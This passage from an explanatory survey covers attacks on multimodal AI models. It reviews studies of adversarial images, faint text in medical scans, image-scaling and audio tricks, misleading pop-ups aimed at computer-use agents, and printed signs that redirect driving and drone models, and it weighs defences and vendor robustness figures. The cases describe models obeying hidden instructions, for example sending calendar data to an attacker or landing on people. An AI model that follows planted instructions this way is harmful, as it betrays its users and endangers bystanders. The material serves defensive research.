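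The high transfer rates also depend on a lenient definition of success. Nie and Jia and their colleagues had each model describe both the altered picture and the target picture, then asked another model to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted a rating of about 0.5 or more as success, which roughly means that the descriptions share a main subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, at a threshold of 0.9, a related attack succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time, depending on the model. Similarity ratings also don't show whether the description of the altered picture still includes its original subject, so some successes at 0.5 are probably descriptions that mix the two pictures.

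A rough replacement is enough for some purposes. Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other unsafe pictures and asked models whether the pictures were unsafe. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the originals and 9.1% of the altered versions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. A service that screened uploads with such a model would let most of the altered pictures through.

Defenders can try to clean a picture before the model receives it. Jia and colleagues tested six ways of doing so on six commercial models. Without cleaning, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. JPEG compression lowered this to 80.3%. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%, and DISCO, which uses a trained network to remove adversarial changes, lowered it to 58.7%. An attacker who expected a particular cleaning step could account for it when searching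 for an adversarial picture, as Athalye and colleagues did with changes of viewpoint, and would probably succeed more often. Letting the model reason for longer does not reliably help either. The pictures made by Nie and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with a high level of it.

### Faint and tiny text on scans and screenshots

In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed a gradient search partly because LLaVA and PandaGPT did not follow instructions written in an image. Newer models read well enough to follow them, so the attacker needs neither the search nor similar open models. The instruction only has to be legible to the model and easy for a person to miss.

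Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this on medical images from 18 patients, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy. All the images showed clearly visible tumours that a tissue examination had confirmed. The user asked the model to describe the image, and the injected instruction told it to report the organ as healthy. The researchers put the instruction in the user's text, in the image or in another image sent just before. Inside images, they wrote it in clear, faint or tiny text. They made 594 attacks on four models that could usually recognise the organ.

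| Model | Tumours missed, no injection | Tumours missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models missed many tumours without any attack, so the second column overstates the injection's effect. The figures also combine instructions in images with those in the user's text, and an attacker who can edit a scan may not be able to edit the doctor's question. Instructions in an earlier image did less harm overall. Faint and tiny text worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of tumours with clear text but only 14% with faint text, perhaps because it often couldn't read the words.

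Clusmann and colleagues point out that many scans reach a hospital from outside, on a disc or through a server, and that a malicious browser extension could alter what a doctor sends to a model. They tried three defences: telling the model to answer ethically, having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the answer, and doing both. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved clearly, with the instruction to answer ethically cutting the share of successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8%. A second copy is a weak check because it reads the same injected instruction and may follow it too.

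All 18 images contained tumours, so the study couldn't show whether an injection can also cause a false alarm. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested for both missed findings and false alarms on surgical video. The on-screen text stated false findings, such as that there was no bleeding, and contained no instructions, so the attack closely resembles the note on the apple. Across 100 clips and eight kinds of task, text shown throughout the clip lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50%, of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24% and of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 16%. On ten clips without bleeding, a false report of bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%.

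Text styled like the device information on a surgical display lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy on ten clips with bleeding from 80% to 50%, the same drop as with conspicuous text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%. Ten clips give rough estimates, but the difference between the models fits the rest of the study, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most robust and its answers sometimes included a warning that the overlaid text did not match the video.

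The researchers also had the models describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before deciding whether there was any. Misleading text on the screen made these descriptions less accurate too. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts perception rather than merely overriding the final answer. That is plausible, but a model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. Asking for the steps helped Qwen 2.5-VL under attack but made o4-mini-high worse.

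Hidden instructions may cause a model that can act on a user's behalf to take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published in October 2025 by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, describes such an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Comet's users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. The researchers hid an instruction on a page in faint light blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot, the software extracted the text and passed it to the language model without separating it from the user's question, and the assistant followed the instruction using the browser's tools. The assistant works with the user's own logins, so such an instruction could direct it to the user's email or bank account. Visible pop-ups can also mislead these assistants,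 but a user would not notice the faint text.

Chaikin and Sahib showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked. Brave competes with Comet and plans its own AI browser, though its researchers reported the flaw to Perplexity nearly three weeks before publishing it. They attribute the flaw to browsers not distinguishing what the user says from what a web page contains. Until browsers make that distinction, the researchers recommend keeping AI browsing separate from ordinary browsing and letting the assistant open websites or read emails only when the user explicitly asks. Filters that check a page's ordinary text for instructions do not stop the attack, because the instructions reach the model through a screenshot.

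### When the model receives a different picture

Faint text is present in the picture that the user sees, but the security company Trail of Bits found a way to hide text that appears only after the user has sent the picture. The attack, described in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), works because many services shrink large pictures before passing them to a model, and the shrinking reveals the text.

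Suppose that a service reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height. Each pixel of the small picture then stands for 16 pixels of the large one. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one of the 16 and ignores the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels it copies can choose the entire small picture while altering only one pixel in 16, or 6.25%, of the large one. Other methods compute a weighted sum:

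new pixel = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₆p₁₆

Bicubic scaling, a common method, gives pixels unequal weights, so an attacker can greatly change the small picture by altering a few pixels with large weights. If all the weights were 1/16, the small picture would look much like the large one seen from further away, and the attacker would have little room to hide anything. The overlapping texts that İncidelen and colleagues tested relied on a related effect, since models could read the shaded text only after the pictures had shrunk.

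A pixel budget is a poor measure of this attack. Some pixels may change by far more than 8/255, yet the full-size picture can look harmless to the user while the model receives large, clear words.

Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, a tool for using Google's Gemini model from a command line. When a user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture, the model followed the hidden instruction and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. It could do this only because the tool was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, in a default configuration that approved every action without asking the user. The scaling attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio and an agent called Genspark. The researchers first had to work out which scaling method each system used, because a picture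 made for one method may not work with another.

Trail of Bits does not consider switching to a less vulnerable scaling method a reliable defence, because attackers are not limited to the three methods it studied. The researchers recommend that services refuse oversized pictures instead of shrinking them, or else show the user exactly what the model will receive. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead. A preview works only if somebody looks at it, which may not happen when an agent collects pictures by itself. The researchers consider it more important that text in a picture never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval. That rule would also limit the damage from faint text and pixel changes, because it applies however the instruction reaches the model. It would not prevent harm caused by the model's answer itself, such as a false description or a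 missed tumour.

### Hidden instructions in sound

A digital recording is also a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one moment. Speech is commonly recorded at 16,000 measurements a second, so a five-second message contains 80,000 numbers. An attacker can follow the gradient through an audio encoder just as through an image encoder. PandaGPT's encoder compresses a whole recording into one list of numbers, no longer than the list that represents a single token of text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues still used this one list to make the model write a full phishing message.

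PandaGPT received the altered files directly. An attacker who plays a sound through a loudspeaker faces the same difficulty as one who sticks a pattern on a road sign, because echoes, background noise and the microphone all change the signal that reaches the model. The attack has to work across many such changes, so it usually has to be louder or more noticeable.

Instructions can be spoken in an audio clip, just as they can be written in a picture. Spoken instructions didn't work on PandaGPT in 2023, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected that they might work on models trained to understand voice commands. Researchers have since studied spoken jailbreaks of GPT-4o and, with access to the weights, audio jailbreaks of SpeechGPT. In those cases the person speaking to the model is the attacker. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), which cites this work, concerns stealthy audio injections against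 multimodal agents, where a hidden instruction could lead to an action as well as a reply.

Converting a recording can change what reaches the model, just as scaling an image can. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the scaling attack, lists audio conversion among the other processing steps that attackers could exploit. A recording with 16,000 measurements a second can't represent tones above 8,000 hertz. At that rate, a 17,000-hertz tone, which many adults can't hear, produces the same measurements as an easily audible 1,000-hertz tone. If software converts a high-quality recording to the lower rate by simply dropping measurements, a sound the user didn't hear can become an audible one in the model's input.

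Good conversion software prevents this by removing the high tones first, but it does not remove an instruction blended into the audible range. A preview is also less practical for sound than for a picture, because the user would have to play the whole converted recording before sending it. Even then, the user might not recognise a change computed with gradients as an instruction.

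## Pop-ups and on-screen images that misdirect computer-use agents

The faint text that fooled the Comet browser was dangerous because Comet's assistant could act with the user's own logins. A computer-use agent operates a computer or browser from screenshots by clicking and typing, often with nobody watching, so an attacker has less need to hide anything. Visible pop-ups, advertisements and product reviews can lead an agent away from its task. Researchers call this visual prompt injection, because the agent treats a request on the screen as if it came from its user.

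### From screenshot to click

An agent works in a loop. Suppose the user asks for the cheapest hotel in New York. Software takes a screenshot and sends it to a vision-language model, along with the task and a record of earlier actions. The model replies with text describing the next action, a second program turns that text into a click or a keystroke, and the software takes a new screenshot of the result. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write one turn of the loop as three functions:

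yₜ = M(Iₜ, b, hₜ)

aₜ = P(yₜ)

Eₜ₊₁ = T(Eₜ, aₜ)

M is the model, Iₜ the screenshot, b the user's task, hₜ the history and yₜ the model's text. The parser P extracts from that text an action aₜ that the computer can perform. T is the computer's response to the action, which changes its state from Eₜ to Eₜ₊₁. The next screenshot shows the new state, so after one wrong click the model may see a page that the attacker wrote entirely.

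Some agents see only pixels, so they have to find a button in the picture and give its screen coordinates. Others also receive a numbered list, taken from the page's code, of the buttons, links and text fields on the page, with the role and label of each. These agents pick an entry by its number, which makes it easier to hit the right button. But for the agents tested by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, the list doesn't include the address that a button leads to. It does include the button's label, such as "Continue", but an agent that sees only pixels can read that too.

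### A polite pop-up with a harmful link

Zhang and colleagues built a test called AdaptiveVPI around that missing address and published it in November 2026. They took screenshots of ten real websites, including Amazon, Booking and the BBC, and placed each of six pop-ups on each screenshot. Two pop-ups asked visitors to confirm that they were human, two asked them to sign in, and two asked for permission to send notifications or add a browser extension. The button on any pop-up could start a file download, open a sign-in page controlled by the attacker or open a page with a button for granting permission. These combinations give 180 pages for each kind of agent and 360 in all.

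The text of these pop-ups contains nothing harmful, and many people would click on them too. An agent that clicks "Continue" has read the screen correctly, unlike CLIP when it mistook the labelled apple for an iPod, but it can't tell from the screen where the button leads. Earlier tests were less subtle. The pop-ups in VPI-Bench, for example, spell out the harmful task.

The attacker in this study can buy an advertising slot or place a pop-up over a page, and controls the page behind the button. The attacker can't change the user's task, the model or the defence. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each attack got:

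- **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement:** the agent clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
- **Compromise:** the agent requests the file, types something into the sign-in page or grants the permission.

If a defence raises an alarm, only the agent's actions before the alarm count towards engagement and compromise. Downloads start without opening another page, so they count only towards compromise. The researchers determined the results from page addresses, recorded actions and server logs instead of asking another model to judge them.

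They ran each page three times on agents built on Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters. With no defence, the attacks compromised the code-reading agent in 89.3% of runs and the pixel-only agent in 92.0%.

The other two measures show what happened in the failed attacks. Whenever the pop-up led to another page, the code-reading agent went there, but in 15.3% of those runs it did nothing on arrival. The pixel-only agent failed to reach the page in 6.7% of runs and completed the harmful act in all the others. Since some attacks fail without any defence, a defence's effect is only the further reduction in successful attacks.

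### Fixed and adapted pages

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven defences for the code-reading agent and ten for the pixel-only one. Some are detectors that inspect the page and raise an alarm. One, DeAction, is a guard that checks whether each action the agent proposes serves the user's task. The rest add warnings or worked examples to the agent's instructions.

The researchers first tested every defence against the same pages, then let the attacker adapt. The adaptive attacker knew how a defence worked but not its weights, and used a language model to revise the pop-up's wording and appearance in response to the defence's output. It had at most ten attempts per page and could not change the kind of request or the harmful act. The researchers then tested the chosen page in three new runs. The table gives compromise rates for some of the defences and averages over all of them.

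| Defence | Code-reading agent, fixed pages | Code-reading agent, adapted pages | Pixel-only agent, fixed pages | Pixel-only agent, adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, a guard | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
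| In-Context Defense, worked examples | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Warning from VPI-Bench | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Average of all defences | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages, and three of the detectors never raised an alarm. Adaptation made a large difference only to the few defences that had worked, so the averages near 92% overstate its effect.

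SnapGuard lost the most when the attacker adapted. It combines a measure of how complex the screenshot looks with a search for phrases that urge the reader to act. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages came from the complexity measure, which the attacker could change, and had little to do with what the pop-ups said. With the pixel-only agent, the alarm usually came late. The agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the runs that had one, and SnapGuard stopped it there before it interacted with the page. All the compromises before adaptation were downloads, which offer no second page to inspect. After adaptation, the agent interacted with the attacker's page in 83.3% of runs, up from none, and the compromise rate rose from 24.3% to 78.3%.

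DeAction and In-Context Defense focus on what the agent does, which is closer to the actual danger. DeAction flagged the notification and extension pop-ups as unrelated to the user's task. Even after adaptation, the code-reading agent it guarded granted permission on only 43.3% of the permission pages. In-Context Defense shows the agent four examples of cautious reasoning, including refusals to enter a password, and it held the pixel-only agent to 46.7% on sign-in pages. Both defenses worked best against the acts they were designed to question.

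Adapted pages also did better against detectors that had never raised an alarm. With one such detector, the compromise rate for the code-reading agent rose from 89.3% to 95.6%. There was no alarm to avoid, so the revisions probably made the pop-up more persuasive to the agent. Zhang and colleagues did not adapt pages to an undefended agent, so the results don't show how much protection the defences still gave against adapted pages.

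The same defences do much better on VPI-Bench, whose pop-ups state the harmful task. On its download pages, the undefended pixel-only agent clicked the harmful button 82.7% of the time. WARD-2B cut this to zero, SnapGuard to 17.3% and DeAction to 32.7%. WARD-2B seems to have learned to recognise harmful requests, which doesn't help when a harmless request comes with a harmful link.

With no defence, the code-reading agent tried to follow VPI-Bench's injected instructions in 98.8% of runs but completed the harmful task in only 35.1%. It succeeded in 59 of 63 runs when it only had to upload a file, but in just 1 of 108 when it also had to delete or edit a file afterwards.

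An attacker doesn't need access to the target agent. Zhang and colleagues took the adapted pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL in at least two of three runs and tested them on agents built on Gemma 4 (12 billion parameters) and Muse Glimmer (30 billion). Averaged over the defences, the pages compromised these agents in 84% to 95% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of agent.

All three models are small, and the websites were mock-ups, each with a picture of the real site behind a pop-up that had only one button. An agent that ignored the pop-up could do little else, which probably raised the compromise rates. To test detectors and guards, the researchers recorded the agent without a defence, then replayed the recording and stopped it at the first alarm. DeAction is designed to return an explanation with each alarm so that the agent can try something else, which a replay can't test.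 Zhang and colleagues also replaced DeAction's own model with Qwen3-VL. They counted any text typed into the sign-in page as a compromise, even if it wasn't a password. But ten attempts is a small number, and a patient attacker might do better.

### What it costs to catch everything

Because WARD-2B missed most of the attacks, Zhang and colleagues retrained it on their own attack pages. The retrained version stopped every attack, for both kinds of agent, but it also flagged pop-ups that had the same layout but contained a legitimate notice and no harmful link.

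| | Original WARD-2B | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise, pixel-only agent | 91.5% | 0% |
| Compromise, code-reading agent | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, pixel-only agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, code-reading agent | 1.1% | 76.7% |

False alarms also rose on VPI-Bench's harmless pop-ups, from zero to between 42% and 46%. If one pop-up in a thousand is malicious, the retrained detector at its highest false-alarm rate would catch that one and also stop the agent at about 766 harmless ones, so users would probably switch it off.

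The perfect score also warrants some caution, because the comparison is with the fixed pages the researchers had used for retraining, and they report no attack adapted to the new detector.

Better training can't fully solve this problem for a detector that sees only the screenshot. If a genuine sign-in request and a fake one look exactly alike, the detector receives the same input for both and flags both equally often, so its detection rate for such pairs equals its false-alarm rate. To tell them apart, it needs other information, such as the address the button links to.

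Checking each action against the task also has a drawback, since it can raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested the defences on ordinary pages, some with a cookie banner. DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs with the code-reading agent, but in only 5 of 60 with the pixel-only agent. The detectors raised none before any retraining.

### Reviews and comments that look genuine

A defender could instead look for signs that somebody has tampered with the screen. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on phone apps in *MIRAGE*. Their attacker can only post content that the app normally displays, such as a product review or a comment. They used an image generator to write misleading text into these parts of 96 screenshots from ten apps, matching each app's style, and produced 1,111 altered screenshots. They gave each one to five models with an ordinary task. An attack succeeded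 if the model chose the attacker's action instead of the one the task required.

Attack success rates ranged from 23.0% for the largest Qwen3-VL model tested to 30.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Success depended much more on the attacker's goal than on the model. Text that led the agent to wait, scroll or open a link worked up to 88% of the time, while attempts to make it go back or press and hold worked far less often. Guo and colleagues did not test the models on the same tasks with unaltered screens, so some of these successes may be mistakes the models would have made anyway.

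The researchers then compared how realistic 200 of the screenshots looked with how many of the five models each screenshot had fooled. The correlation was −0.03, or practically none. This makes sense if the models read the words, since a slightly wrong font doesn't change the meaning. However, the realism ratings came from a language model and agreed only weakly with people's ratings, which also agreed poorly with one another. Noisy ratings can hide a real correlation, so the study doesn't rule one out.

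Guo and colleagues conclude that filtering by visual quality can't reliably stop such attacks. But the lack of correlation between visual quality and attack success shows only that a filter would catch effective and ineffective attacks at the same rate, so one that caught half of all attacks would still stop about half of the successful ones. False alarms are a stronger objection to filtering. When the researchers asked a small model whether each screen was authentic, it caught 58.7% of the altered screenshots but also rejected 36.5% of the clean ones.

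### Pictures computed to trigger a command

Liu and colleagues computed a picture that makes a model write a particular computer command, without the readable text that a pop-up or review relies on. They used the same kind of gradient search as the attacks on chatbots, but confined it to one block of a web page, 700 pixels wide and 500 high. Each pixel value could change by up to about 32 steps out of 255. The attacker had the model's weights, and the researchers made separate pictures for each of five models.

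They tested 15 harmful goals, such as copying a private key, deleting a folder or stopping a service. Combining these with two page designs, four user tasks and the five models gave 600 cases. To do harm, the picture's effect has to get through all three functions in the loop:

1. **The model's output, M.** The text yₜ contains the attacker's whole command. This happened in 507 cases, or 84.5%.
2. **The parsed action, P.** The parser recognises the attacker's action in that text, which means opening a terminal (a window for typing commands) and entering the command. This happened in 282 cases, or 47.0%. In others, the model buried the command in an explanation, garbled it or just clicked somewhere.
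3. **The environment, T.** A check of the computer confirms that the file, setting or service has changed. This happened in 122 cases, or 20.3%. Some actions failed because the wrong window was active, the steps came in the wrong order or the system didn't allow them.

The losses varied widely between agents.

| Model | Command in the output | Action recognised | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
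| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The attack made UI-TARS write the command every time, but this never changed anything on the computer. UI-TARS was therefore the most vulnerable model when measured by commands written, and the safest when measured by changes to the computer. The attack failed because the model often clicked in the wrong place or repeated itself, so a version that operated computers more skilfully might be less safe.

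The parser does not account for all of the first drop. Liu and colleagues describe the output measure in places as an offline test on saved screenshots, while the other two measures come from live web pages, where the browser may crop, compress or slightly shift the picture. In a separate test of small shifts, the picture worked in 11 of 12 trials at the position it was made for, and in none of 96 trials at eight positions around it. An attacker would therefore have to know exactly where on the user's screen the picture would appear.

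All four user tasks involved opening a terminal, which may have made the harmful command easier to trigger. In some successful attacks, the agent ran the attacker's command and then went back to the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates from a smaller picture in *MIRAGE*, which is unrelated to the phone study of the same name. Their attacker controls an advertising slot or product image of about 300 by 300 pixels on a trusted website. They tested 163 tasks on saved screenshots from 137 sites, again with full access to small open models. One of the agents, SeeAct, first describes its next action and then picks the matching button. The attack made SeeAct give the attacker's description in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, and pick the attacker's chosen button in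 70% to 97%. These measures correspond roughly to Liu and colleagues' first two stages and don't show how often the attack would have changed anything on a real computer.

Each picture took about an hour to compute. Dai and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of attacked screenshots and asked which screenshot in each pair looked malicious. People picked the new attack in 22 of 300 comparisons. But the other screenshot always contained a different attack, often a conspicuous one, so the study shows only that the new pictures look less suspicious than those other attacks.

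### What the laboratories report for their own agents

The models in these studies are mostly small and open. The leading laboratories train their models to resist injections and add other safeguards, so their agents may behave very differently. These laboratories publish their own results, but the tests measure different things.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser use, with an adaptive attacker who has 100 attempts in each environment | 8.0% alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
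| Claude Opus 4.6 | Use of a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in material that an agent processes | 3.77% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unintended behaviour during computer use, not attacks | 2.4% |

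For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's documentation in February 2026. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others. The interface also matters, since the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards.

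Opus 5 followed in July 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. But attackers don't choose at random, and a new technique could succeed where the known ones fail. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injections.

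OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol covers instructions in emails, web pages, files, code and the output of other software, so it isn't specific to screenshots. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that the figure is the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%. OpenAI calls its later model, GPT-6 Astra, "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol. The 2.4% in the table, which the developer site Tenten reports, is how often Astra did something unintended while using a computer, compared with 22.0% for Sol, so it doesn't measure robustness to prompt injections.

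None of these results is directly comparable with AdaptiveVPI's 92%. Zhang and colleagues tested no model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and a larger model might well refuse to type a password into an unfamiliar page. But a model that has become very good at ignoring planted instructions can still click on a routine sign-in request, because nothing in the request conflicts with the user's task. An attacker who buys advertising space can show that request to many agents, so even a low success rate per attempt may be worth the price.

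## Printed signs that give orders to cars and drones

A model that reads can follow instructions printed on a street sign, just as a pop-up can misdirect an agent that is looking at a screen. The road-sign detectors in the earlier tests could report only the signs on their lists. Researchers now also use vision-language models to decide what a car or drone should do next, because these models may cope with situations that nobody foresaw in training. The model receives the camera's pictures and writes its decision in words, which other software carries out.

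In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) made readable signs that change this decision. CHAI stands for command hijacking against embodied AI, which is AI that controls a physical machine.

### A sign, a camera and no access to the software

The attacker in this study can show a sign to the vehicle's camera, for example by putting it on a roof they own, or by holding up a display and removing it afterwards. The attacker can't touch the vehicle, alter its software or edit the camera's pictures.

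The attacker doesn't have the model's weights but can send test pictures to the same model beforehand. This is easy if the vehicle uses a commercial model such as GPT-4o, and harder if the manufacturer has trained its own. The attacker also knows the vehicle's task and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Burbano and colleagues justify this assumption by saying such information often appears in product documentation or leaks.

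The attacker has several pictures of the place but doesn't know exactly what the camera will see, so the sign has to work from many positions:

maximise (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ] over π

Here I₁ to Iₙ are the n pictures, and π is the sign's wording and appearance. The function g puts the sign into a picture, f is the model, p is its prompt and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for picture i. The square brackets equal 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the share of pictures in which the attack works. Athalye and colleagues similarly averaged over viewing conditions to make their turtle. But this formula has no ε, because the attacker doesn't mind if people see the sign.

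### Driving, tracking and landing

Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on three systems, using GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

- **Driving.** DriveLM takes pictures from six cameras on a car, asks the model a series of questions about the scene and then asks it for an action. The attacker wants the car to drive on or turn when it should brake for people crossing.
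- **Tracking.** CloudTrack helps a drone to find a described object, here a police car. A detector picks out the cars in view and the model checks each one against the description. The attacker wants it to accept a civilian car.
- **Landing.** A drone has to land in an emergency and the model chooses between two roofs. The attacker wants it to choose the one with people on it.

The driving pictures were real street photographs, and the drone pictures came from a simulator. The researchers added the signs digitally, then tested them on pictures they hadn't used in the search. The table shows the share of trials in which the model gave the attacker's answer.

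| Task and model | Pictures used in the search, no sign | The same, with sign | New pictures, no sign | The same, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 81.8% | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL | 29.4% | 54.7% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 14.5% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 0% | 71.4% |
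| Landing, InternVL | 15.5% | 66.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |

Burbano and colleagues also give a figure of up to 95.5% for tracking in their introduction, higher than either result in their table. *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, an announcement from the lead researchers' university, UC Santa Cruz, repeats the 95.5% and gives 68.1% for landing, perhaps from an earlier version of the paper.

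GPT-4o almost never gave the attacker's answer without a sign, so the attack caused nearly all of its errors. InternVL, however, gave the attacker's answer on a third of new driving pictures with no sign present, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. The signs also carried over to new pictures better on GPT-4o, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. If they are right, improving a model's reading could make it easier to attack.

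The three tasks involve different kinds of mistakes. In the tracking task, the sign falsely labels a civilian car as a police car rather than giving an order, much like the "iPod" note on the apple. A person watching through the drone's camera might believe it too. The landing error is harder to excuse because the people on the roof are in plain view.

Most of these tests used English, but in single examples, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also made GPT-4o turn the car left. An attacker could use a language that few passers-by read. In another example, GPT-4o obeyed the attacker's sign even though the same picture contained a genuine stop sign.

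### A simulated flight and a small robot car

A landing drone takes many pictures, and a sign that works in one might fail in the next. Burbano and colleagues therefore flew a simulated drone towards two neighbouring roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs, even though the drone's height and angle and the light kept changing. The rate for single pictures was 72.8%, but the two tests are not directly comparable because the simulated flight used debris in place of people.

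They then printed signs on paper and tested them on a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second robotic car stood directly ahead, so the right command was to stop. The researchers put the sign on the second car or to one side, and varied the lighting and positions.

| Model | Tells the car to go on, no sign | Sign on the car ahead | Sign to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
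| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The printed signs worked about as well on GPT-4o as the digital ones had, despite the effects of printing, the camera lens and poor light. The researchers calculated these rates from photographs taken with the car's camera, so the rates are for dangerous commands, not collisions. In the trials without a sign, they also removed the objects that had carried it. A sign with harmless words would have been a better comparison, because it would have separated the effect of the attacker's wording from the effect of having any sign.

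### Wording matters more than colour

To find out which part of the sign does the work, Burbano and colleagues made one version with weak wording and carefully chosen colours, and another with wording from their search in plain colours such as black and white. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Task | Weak wording, chosen colours | Searched wording, plain colours | Both chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
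| Driving (only attacks that tell the car to go on) | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| Tracking | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Landing | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |

InternVL's results come in the same order in all three tasks. Poor wording can ruin the attack whatever the sign looks like, and good wording often succeeds without any attention to colour. The size of the gap between good and poor wording is less certain. For tracking and landing, the researchers took the poor wording from another method's failures, so it was bound to do badly. For driving, they picked it at random from their own candidates, and there the gap is only 8 points.

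Appearance still made a large difference in the landing task, where the rate rose from 25.5% to 72.8%. Some of that rise may come from choosing the best phrase, because the 25.5% figure, for plain colours, covers every candidate phrase. But in one driving example, the same word failed in one pair of colours and succeeded in another. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the professors who led the work, told UC Santa Cruz that the team doesn't know why such changes matter.

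Wording matters for these signs, unlike for the stickers and patches on road signs, whose patterns need not mean anything. Burbano and colleagues also computed such a patch for the landing task, with full access to the weights of LLaVA 1.6. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and reached 40% only when it covered 64%, which would be impossible on a real roof. They didn't try the patch on GPT-4o or InternVL, so its results are only roughly comparable with those of the signs.

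Patches may work better in other settings. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) describes a patch that, when placed on a bus shelter's advertising panel, stops a driving model from detecting a pedestrian on a crossing.

### Signs fitted to a single view

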